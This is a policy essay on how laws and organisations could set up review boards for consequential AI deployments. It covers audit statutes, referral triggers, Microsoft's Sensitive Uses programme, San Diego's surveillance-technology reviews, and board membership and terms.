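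Illinois was the first American state to order outside audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million, who must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

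Each year the auditor will report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures from it and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also set out the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. State officials can read the whole report, while the public gets a summary. The law is an advance on the White House accord because the state can enforce it. But the Illinois auditors, like the accord's, will examine the developer and not the employers who use its model.

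California has repeatedly failed to pass a law requiring independent AI audits. Its 2025 laws on frontier models (SB 53) and companion chatbots (SB 243) both passed without the audit requirements that were in earlier versions. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that no bill requiring such audits had become law in the state. It suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit AI systems, what standards apply, and how to keep auditors independent and competent. Business groups opposing one bill had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession.

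Their point was valid, but also convenient for them. Few people will train as auditors if no one has to hire them, and legislators hesitate to require audits while there are so few auditors. SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, may solve this problem by defining the profession first. A legislature that wanted review boards would face a smaller version of the problem, since a board needs only a few technical members and can call in experts.

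### Permission in advance

A statute can give decisions about a disputed technology to a body of experts and non-experts, as British fertility law does. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to create or use human embryos outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The Authority's chair and deputy chair cannot be doctors or people who work in the field. Doctors and scientists in the field, together with those who fund such research, must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members, so experts are always represented but cannot outvote everyone else.

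Some of the Authority's decisions are as specific as those of an IRB. Since 2015, clinics have been able to apply to use mitochondrial donation to stop a mother from passing on a serious disease. The technique combines the parents' genetic material with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. Parliament decided that it could be lawful, and the Authority licenses the clinic and then decides each patient's case separately. A clinic that disagrees with a licensing decision can ask for reconsideration, appeal to a separate committee, and go to court on a point of law.

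This is a good division of labour for AI as well. Elected legislators would settle whether a kind of use is ever acceptable, and a mixed body would decide whether a particular organisation may go ahead with it and how. But fertility clinics are few, specialised and already used to inspection, while millions of employers might buy a hiring tool, too many for a single national authority to license one by one. Such an authority could license police forces' use of face recognition, or the use of software that decides benefit claims.

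In the United States, proposals to require prior permission apply to models. Three federal bills and drafts would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block a dangerous model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer. None was law on December 4, 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, licensed IVOs would have assessed the largest developers every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

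In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which also relied on IVOs and would have overridden some state laws on AI. None of the three later proposals would override stronger state laws.

A national regulator is the right body to stop a model that is dangerous wherever it is used, but thresholds set for such models exclude nearly all other systems. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A benefits algorithm could wrongly cut off thousands of families and still fall far below that threshold.

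### What the laws actually require

| Law or proposal | Who makes the judgement | What it produces | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft privacy bill, 2015 | A board inside or outside the company | Four findings on a use of data | Never passed |
| Connecticut IVO pilot | A private verifier | Verification that may help in court | Passed; starts October 2027 |
| California SB 813 | A private verifier, if a company hires one | An assessment | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 |
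| Canadian directive | Chosen experts, then officials | A published review and internal approval | Issued in 2019 |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | The agency itself | Tests and an impact assessment | Issued in April 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Provider and deployer, sometimes a notified body | Conformity and rights assessments | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor | A compliance report | Signed; audits start in January 2028 |
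| UK fertility law | A statutory authority with lay members | A licence or a refusal | In force |
| Federal AI bills of 2026 | A regulator in the Department of Commerce | Power to block a model | Not passed |

Only the British law requires a mixed body to judge particular uses and gives it the power to refuse them. The 2015 draft included the right questions but did not require mixed membership.

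Connecticut has, however, included IRB review in a technology law, though the provision doesn't concern AI. The act that created the IVO pilot also lets people tell data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to delete the data they hold. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the bill, a broker may keep the data for research in the public interest if an IRB or a similar independent body approves and monitors the research. That body must find that keeping the data is likely to bring substantial benefits beyond the broker, that the benefits outweigh the privacy risks, and that the broker has reasonable safeguards.

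These tests are nearly the same as those in the 2015 draft. So legislators will write a board's judgement into law when they can name a familiar kind of board. No familiar kind exists yet for AI deployments, so a statute would have to describe one from scratch.

### What a statute would have to settle

The law would need a list of covered uses, such as face recognition by police or automated decisions on benefit claims, because a board that chose its own cases would face constant argument over its authority. There is a real danger of making the list too narrow. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that the law's scope seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. An agency should be able to add uses after public consultation. The statute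 also has to define when an approved use counts as a new one. Connecticut's pilot sensibly calls for reassessment after a material change to a model's training data, deployment context or intended use.

Someone must then accredit the boards. GAO investigators were able to register a fictitious IRB because the government kept a list of boards without checking the entries. SB 813 lists reasonable grounds for removing an IVO, including false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Connecticut adds a better ground, which applies when a serious flaw in the verifier's methods leads a verified model to cause the kind of harm the verifier said it would prevent. Accreditation for review boards should include a similar ground, so that a board can lose its status for bad decisions. The legislature would also have to pay for inspectors.

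The law can establish the duty to submit with a short rule that a deployer may not start a covered use until an accredited board has approved it, and that management may not overrule a refusal. Getting the evidence to the board is harder. A deployer that buys its system often does not have the test results, so the duty must extend to the developer. The EU AI Act already requires makers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on them, while protecting trade secrets. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid finding, so that nobody gains by withholding information. The equivalent for a board is to withhold approval while evidence is missing.

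That rule could be unfair if a board kept asking for more, so the board needs a deadline and the deployer needs somewhere to complain. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a neutral arbitrator make final rulings on disputes about access. Affected people, as well as the deployer, should be able to appeal against the decision itself. If only the deployer can appeal, a board will learn that only refusals get it into trouble. The appeal body could check whether the board followed its criteria and considered the evidence, and send the case back if it did not. If the appeal body decided every case afresh, it would replace the board as the decision-maker.

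California's final wording on liability is a good model. A court could take a board's approval into account, but the approval would not defeat a claim from someone the system harmed. Board members need protection, since few people would volunteer if a disappointed company could sue them personally. The Great American AI Act would have protected IVOs from any suit except over wilful misconduct. This is too generous for an organisation that earns money from its findings, because it would cover careless approvals as well as honest mistakes. It makes more sense to protect individual members who act in good faith and hold the organisation liable for negligence.

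Companies will worry about revealing secrets, sometimes with good reason. A welfare agency shouldn't have to publish the exact signals its fraud score uses, because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. It has no comparable reason to hide how often the score flags honest claimants. Under SB 813, an IVO that redacts part of its annual report must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company and the supervising body receive everything, while the public receives a statement of what the verifier examined, the result and its limits. A board's public statement should also give its reasons, including those of members who disagreed.

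Penalties have to suit the offender. The 2015 draft allowed fines of up to $35,000 for each day of a violation or, after a notice from the FTC, up to $5,000 for each person affected, with a ceiling of $25 million. The largest AI companies could treat a fine of that size as a routine expense. Fining a public agency makes even less sense, because the money comes out of the service its claimants depend on. A regulator should be able to order either kind of deployer to switch off the system and reconsider the decisions the system made without approval. Having to reopen ten thousand claims would deter a welfare agency much more than a fine.

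### Whether to require boards now

A mandate could lock in methods that don't work. It is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Once a legislature requires a procedure, companies build departments around it, consultants sell it, and both have reasons to resist changing it. The Common Rule barely changed from 1991 to 2017, while research changed enormously. The Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that a badly designed system may protect AI companies more than people, for instance by giving the companies a certificate to show whenever someone complains.

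The argument against waiting for voluntary practice to mature is that voluntary boards tend to disappear or get ignored when they matter most, as happened at Google and Axon. Companies may not keep their boards long enough for anyone to learn from them. Bad voluntary practices can also become standard. Kalkar and colleagues fear this is already happening with evaluators who work inside AI companies on the companies' terms.

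The reply is stronger on the board's independence than on its methods. Legislators know enough to require a board to include outsiders and publish its reasons, and to bar management from overruling it, but nobody yet knows the best way to test a hiring tool for unfairness to people returning from illness. A statute could set the rules on independence and leave the methods to guidance that an agency must regularly review and revise as appropriate, as SB 813 requires for its IVO criteria.

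A legislature could also begin by requiring review of government's own AI systems. It already controls their budgets, and people who depend on a government benefit can't get it from another provider. There are also fewer of these systems, so fewer boards would be needed, and it would be easier to find competent members and inspect the boards' work.

Connecticut was right to build an evaluation into its pilot, but the design will make it hard to learn much. The evaluation is due by December 31, 2028, only fifteen months after the pilot starts. The participating companies will be volunteers, probably the more careful ones, so a low rate of harm among them would be weak evidence that the pilot works. A state could learn more by requiring board approval for benefits software in some counties first and comparing wrongful refusals there with those in the rest.

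## Deciding which AI uses go to the board

A law or company policy that creates a review board must also specify which cases the board reviews. *RAI Risk Committee*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a committee that typically reviews all of an organisation's AI projects. This could work in a firm with twenty projects, but a large employer or a city has far too many, so it needs written criteria for which ones go to the board. Criteria that are too narrow let harmful uses go live before the board has heard of them, while criteria that are too broad leave harmful uses waiting as the board reviews trivial ones.

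### Writing the triggers

Independent verification organisations face the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that they consider, among other things, how severe and reversible the harm could be, how autonomously the system acts, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are, whether they can contest a decision, and how well existing oversight could assess the system. A review board should also consider how novel the use is and whether internal reviewers disagree about it, because both novelty and disagreement suggest that the routine checks are not enough.

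A criterion for referring AI uses to the board works only if two people would usually classify the same case the same way. "Significant impact on individuals" fails this test. A team building software to rank job applicants may believe the software has little impact because a recruiter makes the final choice. The conditions below are easier to check, though the thresholds are only illustrations.

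| Criterion | A condition that staff could check |
|---|---|
| Severity | The output can cost someone a job, a home, a benefit, a loan or their liberty, or can lead to serious injury |
| Reversibility | The organisation could not fully restore a wronged person's position within 30 days |
| Scale | The system will affect more than 10,000 people a year |
| Vulnerability | Those affected include children, prisoners or people who rely on the service for income, housing or care |
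| Ability to contest | People will not know that the system played a part, or cannot reach anyone with the power to change the result |
| Novelty | The board has never reviewed a similar use, or the developer has not tested the system for this one |
| Disagreement | Any legal, privacy, security or technical reviewer objects in writing |

Severe potential harm should be enough on its own to send a use to the board. Scale alone should not be enough, because a spam filter affects millions of people but rarely harms any of them seriously. Scale matters more when the harm is moderate, as with a system that makes one in ten claimants travel to an office to prove their identity.

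An organisation can easily misjudge whether its decisions are reversible. A welfare agency that wrongly stops a payment can correct its records in a minute and send the arrears, but the claimant may already have lost a tenancy. The reversibility condition should therefore be about the person's position rather than the agency's records. An appeal that takes six months likewise does little for someone who needs the payment for this week's rent.

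After the board has decided several cases about one kind of use, such as scheduling software, it can write down the conditions it keeps imposing and let staff apply them. The board can then spend its time on uses it does not yet understand.

Disagreement among internal reviewers is the easiest trigger to use for board review, because it relies on what the organisation's own experts already know. It works only if one written objection is enough to send a case to the board. If the internal committee can outvote the objector, the board will mostly see cases that worried no one. Some reviewers may object too readily, but the organisation can address this by tracking how often the board agrees with them.

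### A list, a score or someone's judgement

A fixed list names the covered uses in advance, as the legal risk categories in the EU's AI Act do. Buyers can check it easily, and an inspector can see at once whether a deployer ignored it. But a list covers only the uses its writers thought of, and it encourages people to describe their projects in words it doesn't use. For example, an employer might call software that ranks job applicants a "candidate engagement tool".

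A scoring rule, such as Canada's questionnaire for federal departments, can cover uses that nobody listed. It can also rank cases, which helps when the board is busy. Its weakness is that low scores on some criteria can offset high scores on others. Suppose a rule gives up to three points each for severity, irreversibility, scale, vulnerability and difficulty of contesting, and refers any use that scores at least ten. Software that advises a small county on removing children from their parents could score three each for severity, irreversibility and vulnerability. It would score zero for scale, because it affects forty families a year, and zero for difficulty of contesting, because a judge hears every case. Its total would be nine, so it would not go to the board. A simple fix is to refer any use with the top score for severity, whatever its total.

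Referral by judgement can catch unusual cases that lists and scoring scales would miss, but the results depend on who is judging. An employee who has just read about a scandal will refer more cases than a colleague facing a deadline, and it is hard to prove either of them wrong.

The three methods work best together. A short list can cover the uses that must always go to the board, a few questions can sort the rest, and anyone with a serious worry can still refer a case that the list and questions missed. The questions should ask for facts, because the project team will usually answer them. "Will the output affect who gets an interview?" is harder to answer misleadingly than "Is this use high-risk?" Microsoft now does something similar in its ordinary reviews of generative AI. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), employees answer a few fact-based questions, software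 routes them to the relevant requirements, and the company has added quality checks on the results.

### Who may refer a case

Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* treats who must consult a committee and who may consult it as parts of the same design question. The project owner should have a duty to refer, since the owner knows the most about the system. But the owner also has the most to lose from a delay, so other people need a right to refer.

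Staff are the obvious people to refer AI uses to the board, including salespeople, who hear how customers plan to use the system. They need protection from retaliation and a way to reach the board without going through the project's manager.

Affected people can report what happens after testing ends, but only if they know that an AI system was involved. A claimant may think a stopped payment was bad luck, but an advice centre that has seen twenty identical letters can recognise a pattern. Unions, advice centres and similar groups should therefore be able to refer a use on other people's behalf. A complaint should lead to a referral when it suggests that the use meets a trigger. Appeals against individual decisions, such as the stopped payment, should go to someone else rather than the board.

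The board should also be able to call in a case itself. It therefore needs a register of the organisation's AI uses and notice of planned purchases. Without them, it can call in only the uses its members happen to hear about.

### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft has published the fullest corporate example of selective referral. Its Sensitive Uses programme began in 2017 or 2018 (the company's documents differ) and has operated from its Office of Responsible AI since 2019. Microsoft explained in 2023 that it had added a review of high-impact cases because it could not reduce every consideration to "an exhaustive set of pre-defined rules".

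Employees must report a system if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of three things:

- have a consequential effect on an individual's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory might;
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights, as cameras with computer vision in public spaces could restrict the right to assemble.

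The word "misuse" widens these triggers considerably, because a team cannot avoid review by citing its product's advertised purpose. In 2023 the first trigger referred to effects on "a user's" legal status or life opportunities, whereas Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of 2024 uses "an individual's". Read literally, the older wording would have missed a job applicant, since the user of hiring software is the recruiter.

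Microsoft has published its case numbers for overlapping periods:

| Period | Cases |
|---|---|
| July 2019 to May 2023 | Over 600, including almost 150 from July 2022 |
| Calendar year 2023 | 300 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | About 550, by subtraction from the totals |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 450 |
| All cases from 2019 to June 2026 | Over 1,900 |

The figure of 550 is approximate because Microsoft gives its totals as "over" a round number. That is about 370 a year, so the caseload has risen steadily but not dramatically since 2023. Generative AI made up nearly 70% of cases in 2023 and 77% in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). In the latest year, more than 30% of cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Over the same twelve months, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500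 ordinary reviews of generative AI.

These numbers suggest that the triggers are selective enough for the programme to survive. They are weak evidence of accuracy, since the caseload could be stable because the triggers work or because teams have learned not to mention certain projects.

After a report, Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team triages the case by examining the impact assessment and product documents with the project team and its Responsible AI Champion, an employee who promotes the company's rules within a business unit. Particularly novel or high-impact cases go to a panel of Microsoft experts in fields such as engineering, human rights and law. The Sensitive Uses team then adds project-specific requirements to the company's general standard. Microsoft rejects some projects. For example, it turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body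 cameras and dashboard cameras, because it judged the use premature.

Microsoft's training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows another police case through an earlier version of the process. A law enforcement agency wanted face recognition for three purposes: to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, to speed up check-in at prisons, and to verify prisoners' identities as they moved around. An employee submitted all three, and the champion looked for guidance from similar past cases. All three then went to a working group of experts, which decided each one separately. The group would not support the use at traffic stops, where a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest, and the agency dropped it. The group allowed a trial inside prisons on condition that people kept control of the system, staff received training, and the agency came back to Microsoft before going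 further.

This is good evidence that triggers should refer uses, rather than products, to the board. A review of "face recognition for police" would have had to accept or refuse all three purposes together.

Reviews can also reduce later work. The programme produced a policy that requires customers to apply for access to some of Microsoft's more sensitive services and explain how they plan to use them. One of these services is Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic copy of a person's voice. After several reviews, Microsoft defined the acceptable uses and required the speaker's consent. It could then check new customers against those conditions.

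Microsoft employees sort, review and decide all of the programme's cases. In the process the training module describes, senior leaders made the final decision on novel, high-impact cases. Neither the drivers nor the prisoners had a representative. An independent board could copy the intake process without keeping decisions inside the company or leaving the people affected unrepresented.

### Narrow triggers for genes, pathogens and weapons

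American science agencies have tried sending only exceptional cases to a special committee. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, when scientists were worried about the new ability to combine genes from different organisms. The committee later discussed proposed gene-therapy trials in public. By 2013 the field had matured, and an Institute of Medicine panel recommended reserving this extra review for exceptional trials, since the FDA, IRBs and local biosafety committees already examined every trial.

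After NIH changed its rules in 2016, a trial normally went to the committee only if a local reviewing body requested a review and the trial had an unusual feature, such as a delivery method that nobody had used in people or a possible toxicity that was not widely understood. In 2019 NIH ended these reviews and gave the committee a new name and a broader advisory role on emerging biotechnology.

Closing a special review can be the right decision when other bodies have learned to do the work, and an AI board should be willing to hand over a category of cases for the same reason. But most AI uses outside healthcare have no counterpart to the FDA and local committees, so a board that gave up a category would often leave nobody to review those cases.

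The federal review of enhanced pathogens is a less encouraging precedent. Starting in 2017, a group at HHS was responsible for reviewing proposed research that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Funding agencies first had to refer any project that they "reasonably anticipated" would have such a result. In about five years, the group reviewed only three projects. GAO concluded in 2023 that HHS had not made clear what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The government issued a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

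Three cases might have been the right number, because few laboratories do this work. But the group had no good way to know, since it saw only the cases the funding agency sent. The trigger also depended on a prediction by people who wanted to support the research. An AI trigger that applies when a deployer "anticipates serious harm" would have the same flaw. In addition, a deployer that anticipated serious harm would probably not plan to launch.

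Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires review by default. Senior defence officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before anyone fields it, unless it fits a listed exemption. The exemptions depend on what a weapon does. For example, one covers certain human-supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against attacks too fast for people to answer one by one.

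Because the policy lists exemptions rather than covered weapons, an unfamiliar design goes to review by default. Reviewing it twice is also sensible, because officials can stop a bad idea before anyone has spent much on it and check the finished weapon later. However, the reviewers all belong to the defence establishment, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A civilian board could use the same default for a short list of sensitive fields, such as policing and benefits, but applying it to every piece of office software would give the board more cases than it could handle.

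### San Diego's backlog

San Diego adopted a broad trigger for review in 2022, when it passed an ordinance on surveillance technology after a controversy over streetlight cameras whose use the city had not disclosed. City departments must send an impact report and a use policy for each technology to a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board, and then ask the City Council for approval. Much of this equipment is not AI, but deciding which cases need review poses the same problem.

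The ordinance also covered technology the city already had, and gave departments one year to get it approved. They identified hundreds of items. KPBS (2023), the local public broadcaster, reported that none had reached the Council by July 2023, and that the Council moved the deadline to September 2026 and narrowed the definition of surveillance technology. StateScoop put the total at 300 items and reported that the city could meet the new deadline if it reviewed seven or eight items a month. Some reviews took city agencies hundreds of hours.

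Public meetings added to the load. The police had about 70 technologies, and according to Governing, discussing each one separately in every council district would have taken more than 600 meetings. The department considered presenting them all at once from a church and streaming the presentation to the other districts, but critics thought this went against the spirit of the law.

By December 2023 the Council had fully approved only a handful of items. KPBS's *Gloria pushes for substantial changes to San Diego's surveillance technology rules* (2023) reports that the mayor's office complained that the list included internet search engines and software for email newsletters. The complaint was fair, but the Council went well beyond such software and exempted security cameras at public facilities, a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also use, and city staff on federal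 task forces, as Courthouse News reported. Whatever the case for these exemptions, a shared police database is not trivial. A trigger that covers too much gives its opponents a good argument for narrowing it, and they may remove more than the harmless items.

The board also reviews technologies already in use each year. On April 30, 2026, it split 54 police technologies into two reports, one on automatic licence-plate readers and the other on the remaining 53. Several members of the public had urged the board not to become a rubber stamp. It accepted continued use of the 53, on the understanding that the police would act on its written recommendations, and rejected the plate readers until the police had addressed its concerns. Both votes were unanimous, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026).

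Singling out the most disputed technology was probably the best use of the board's time, even though accepting 53 technologies in one vote looks like a rubber stamp. At its own yearly review in November, the Council withdrew its authorisation for the police department's cameras from Flock, a plate-reader company, but KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reported that the cameras were still in place.

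The board had not cleared the original backlog either. In April, a city official expected it to finish reviewing the remaining technologies, about two dozen from other departments, by September. By July, the plan was only to start those reviews by September (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *Minutes of Meeting*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the city had made the opposite mistake by acquiring Flock Nova in December 2025 without telling the board, the Council or the public. The software brings together police data from sources such as plate readers and emergency calls. The police said Nova was exempt because it only analysed data from technology the city had already approved, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). They also said they were not using it and had no plans to add plate-reader data. Councilmember Henry Foster III called the use of the exemption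 inappropriate, while the mayor's office said the city followed the ordinance in making such decisions.

San Diego's ordinance applies to tools that count as surveillance technology, and departments judge whether their own tools qualify, as Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) explains. As a result, it could require review of a search engine but not of software for combining police records. A trigger based on effects would send Nova to the board but not the newsletter software, because joining two approved sources can reveal things about a person that neither reveals alone. A new combination of data should therefore count as a new use.

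The board's chair, Tim Blood, did not challenge the decision on Nova. He asked that board members and the city attorney's office discuss closer cases, and that the city notify the board before signing such contracts. The city attorney's office said it gives advice on exemptions but does not make the final decision. A better rule would name the person who decides, require written reasons, and send the board every claimed exemption before the contract is signed. Members could read a page about each in a few minutes and call in any that worried them for review.

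### How much a trigger can send

An example with invented figures shows how the two errors affect each other. Suppose an organisation starts 1,200 new AI uses a year, of which 36 are truly consequential. Its board can hear eight cases a month, or 96 a year.

The first trigger catches 90% of the consequential uses and also flags 10% of the other 1,164. The board therefore receives about 32 consequential cases and 116 false alarms. Nearly four out of five cases are false alarms because even a small error rate produces many of them when most uses are harmless.

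| Trigger | Consequential uses sent | Other uses sent | Total | Consequential uses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 10% of the rest | 32 | 116 | 149 | 4 |
| Catches 90%, flags 4% of the rest | 32 | 47 | 79 | 4 |
| Catches 75%, flags 4% of the rest | 27 | 47 | 74 | 9 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.)

With 149 cases and room for 96, the board ends its first year 53 cases behind. If it takes cases in the order they arrive, it will hear about 21 of the 32 consequential ones. What happens to the other 11 depends on the rule for waiting cases. If no use may launch without approval, those 11 do no harm yet, but about 40 harmless uses are delayed too, and managers start lobbying for exemptions. If a use may launch when the board misses its deadline, a trigger that looks 90% effective will protect people from fewer than 60% of the uses it was written for.

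Cutting false alarms to 4% solves the problem, as long as the trigger still catches as many uses that need review. The most likely way to do this is to add a second check, in which a trained member of the board's staff spends an hour on each of the 149 cases and sends back the obviously harmless ones, with a short reason that the board can check.

Simply raising the threshold is easier, but it tends to screen out consequential uses as well. In the last row of the table, it spares the board only five more hearings a year, while the number of consequential uses that go unreviewed rises from about four to nine. That is not worthwhile for a board that already had room for 79 cases. An overloaded board might reasonably accept it for a while, because it would hear all 27 of the consequential uses it received, instead of 21 out of 32.

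In practice nobody knows that there are 36 consequential uses, so the organisation has to estimate how many its trigger misses. The board in the last row has about 22 spare hearings a year, which it could give to uses that the trigger cleared. A random sample of 22 would have about a one in six chance of including a consequential use, because only nine of the roughly 1,126 cleared uses are consequential. The board would do better to look at uses that narrowly escaped the trigger, drew complaints or worried staff.

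## Choosing the members, the funding and the powers

A board needs enough members to read every case file properly, and Schuett and colleagues suggest setting its size by its workload. They report that most corporate AI ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members, though Google's short-lived council had eight and Meta's Oversight Board had 22. Larger boards can take more cases and include more kinds of people, but their members find it harder to talk and agree. A conflict of interest does more damage on a small board because one biased vote may decide the result.

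A board of fifteen could split into three panels of five. With 96 cases a year, each panel would hear 32, or fewer than three a month. If each case took a member a day and a half, members would work about four days a month, which people with other jobs could manage if they were paid. Panels may disagree with each other, as IRBs do, so the full board should hear any case that would set a precedent.

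The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews federal counterterrorism programmes, shows the risk of making a board too small. It has five members, only the chair works full-time, and vacancies have often stopped it from operating, according to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, one of them identified as a technologist. A deployment review board should have its own technical staff and let departing members stay until their replacements arrive.

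### The mix of members

Without a technical member, a board may accept claims that the developer's test results don't support. It also needs someone who has worked in the field. A former benefits caseworker, for example, would know that staff with forty cases a day will rarely question the software. A lawyer can tell the others which conditions the deployer could lawfully accept. Lay members can ask why the organisation wants the system at all, a question specialists may stop asking once they get interested in how it works.

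In a survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. That is reasonable for a body that tests systems, but a review board also decides whether other people should bear a known risk, and engineers have no special authority on that question. Lawyers can also dominate a board. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, who is a lawyer, writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that the board needs fewer lawyers and more everyday users.

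British fertility law requires experts to make up between a third and a half of the ordinary members, and a similar rule would suit AI review boards. A board of fifteen might have six technical and field experts, two lawyers, three lay members and four people from affected groups. Each panel of five would have two experts, one lay member and at least one person from an affected group.

### Seats for affected people

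The best-developed American model for including affected people comes from drug regulation. AIDS patients pressed the FDA to consider their experience, and the agency now recruits and trains patient representatives who take part in decisions on trial design, risks and benefits, and labelling. In the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), Anna Lenhart proposes a similar program for people subject to decisions by AI systems. Under her proposal, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, would try including these representatives in its purchases of AI systems, and NIST would try including them in its standards work.

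Part of Lenhart's argument is that statistics cannot settle what is fair, because some measures of fairness conflict. Suppose a fraud score catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones in two districts, each with 1,000 claimants. One district has 200 fraudulent claims and the other has 50. (The figures are invented.)

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 | 40 |
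| Honest claims flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 30% |

Honest claimants in both districts have the same one in ten chance of being flagged. But a flag in District B is wrong more than twice as often as one in District A, so investigators who treat all flags alike will mostly be bothering honest people there. The agency could raise the threshold in District B, but then the error rates would differ between the districts. Someone has to choose which disparity to accept, and people who have been through a fraud investigation know things about the harm it does that a statistician doesn't.

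Lenhart warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people for show and gives them no influence. A board risks this if it gives people a seat but no vote. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) go further in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. They want people from surveilled communities to have the same decision-making power as technical experts on bodies that govern surveillance systems.

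Affected people who sit on a board have a stake in the outcome, but it differs from a shareholder's stake in one contract, and excluding them doesn't make the board neutral when the deployer has supplied most of the evidence. A claimant whose own appeal is pending should still sit out a case about the software that decided their claim. A harder problem is that no one person can speak for every claimant. It would help to appoint more than one such member, and to pay and train them. Advice centres and claimants' groups could nominate candidates. Members who currently depend on the agency also need protection from retaliation, and some former claimants may be freer to speak.

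### A small professional world

Financial conflicts are relatively easy to write rules about, but many AI evaluators also know the people they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff and contractors. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which they quote, found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and companies, and worried that similar ideas about AI risk could produce a "monoculture".

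Even an honest evaluator in this position may think a benefits system that wrongly stops payments is too ordinary to investigate if everyone in their circle worries about models that help build weapons, and no disclosure form will reveal that bias. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.

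A review board can find independent experts more easily, because most of its cases don't require someone who has worked on the largest models. For example, a statistician who has evaluated job-training schemes can check a hiring tool's error rates, and may never have met anyone at the company that built it.

### Appointment, terms and pay

Google's council collapsed over its first appointments. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special formation committee, like the one Meta used, should choose a board's first members, and that it should have enough time and knowledge to do so. They think a board stays more independent if it then chooses its own new members, because otherwise the company can gradually change the board's direction. But members who choose their successors tend to choose people like themselves, which would make a monoculture worse. For a board with legal powers, it would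 be better to divide appointments among several bodies, such as a legislature, a professional society, a trade union and a federation of advice centres, so that none of them appoints a majority.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. Renewal keeps experienced people, but it gives a member who wants another term an incentive to please whoever grants it. One-year terms, which Anthropic's trustees have, strengthen that incentive. A single term of five or six years, with a few members leaving each year, removes it and still keeps some experience on the board.

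Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and that no member be removed for how they voted on a case. Who employs the members also matters. The Oversight Board's members have contracts with a legal entity under Meta's trust, not with Meta itself, and that entity can end a contract only if separate trustees, who serve fixed terms, agree.

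Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators recuse themselves if they or an immediate family member owns shares in the company they are evaluating. They would also bar verifiers from selling advice to companies they evaluate. American law already places similar restrictions on financial auditors. Board members should likewise not consult for a company with a case before the board, either during their term or for a year or two afterwards.

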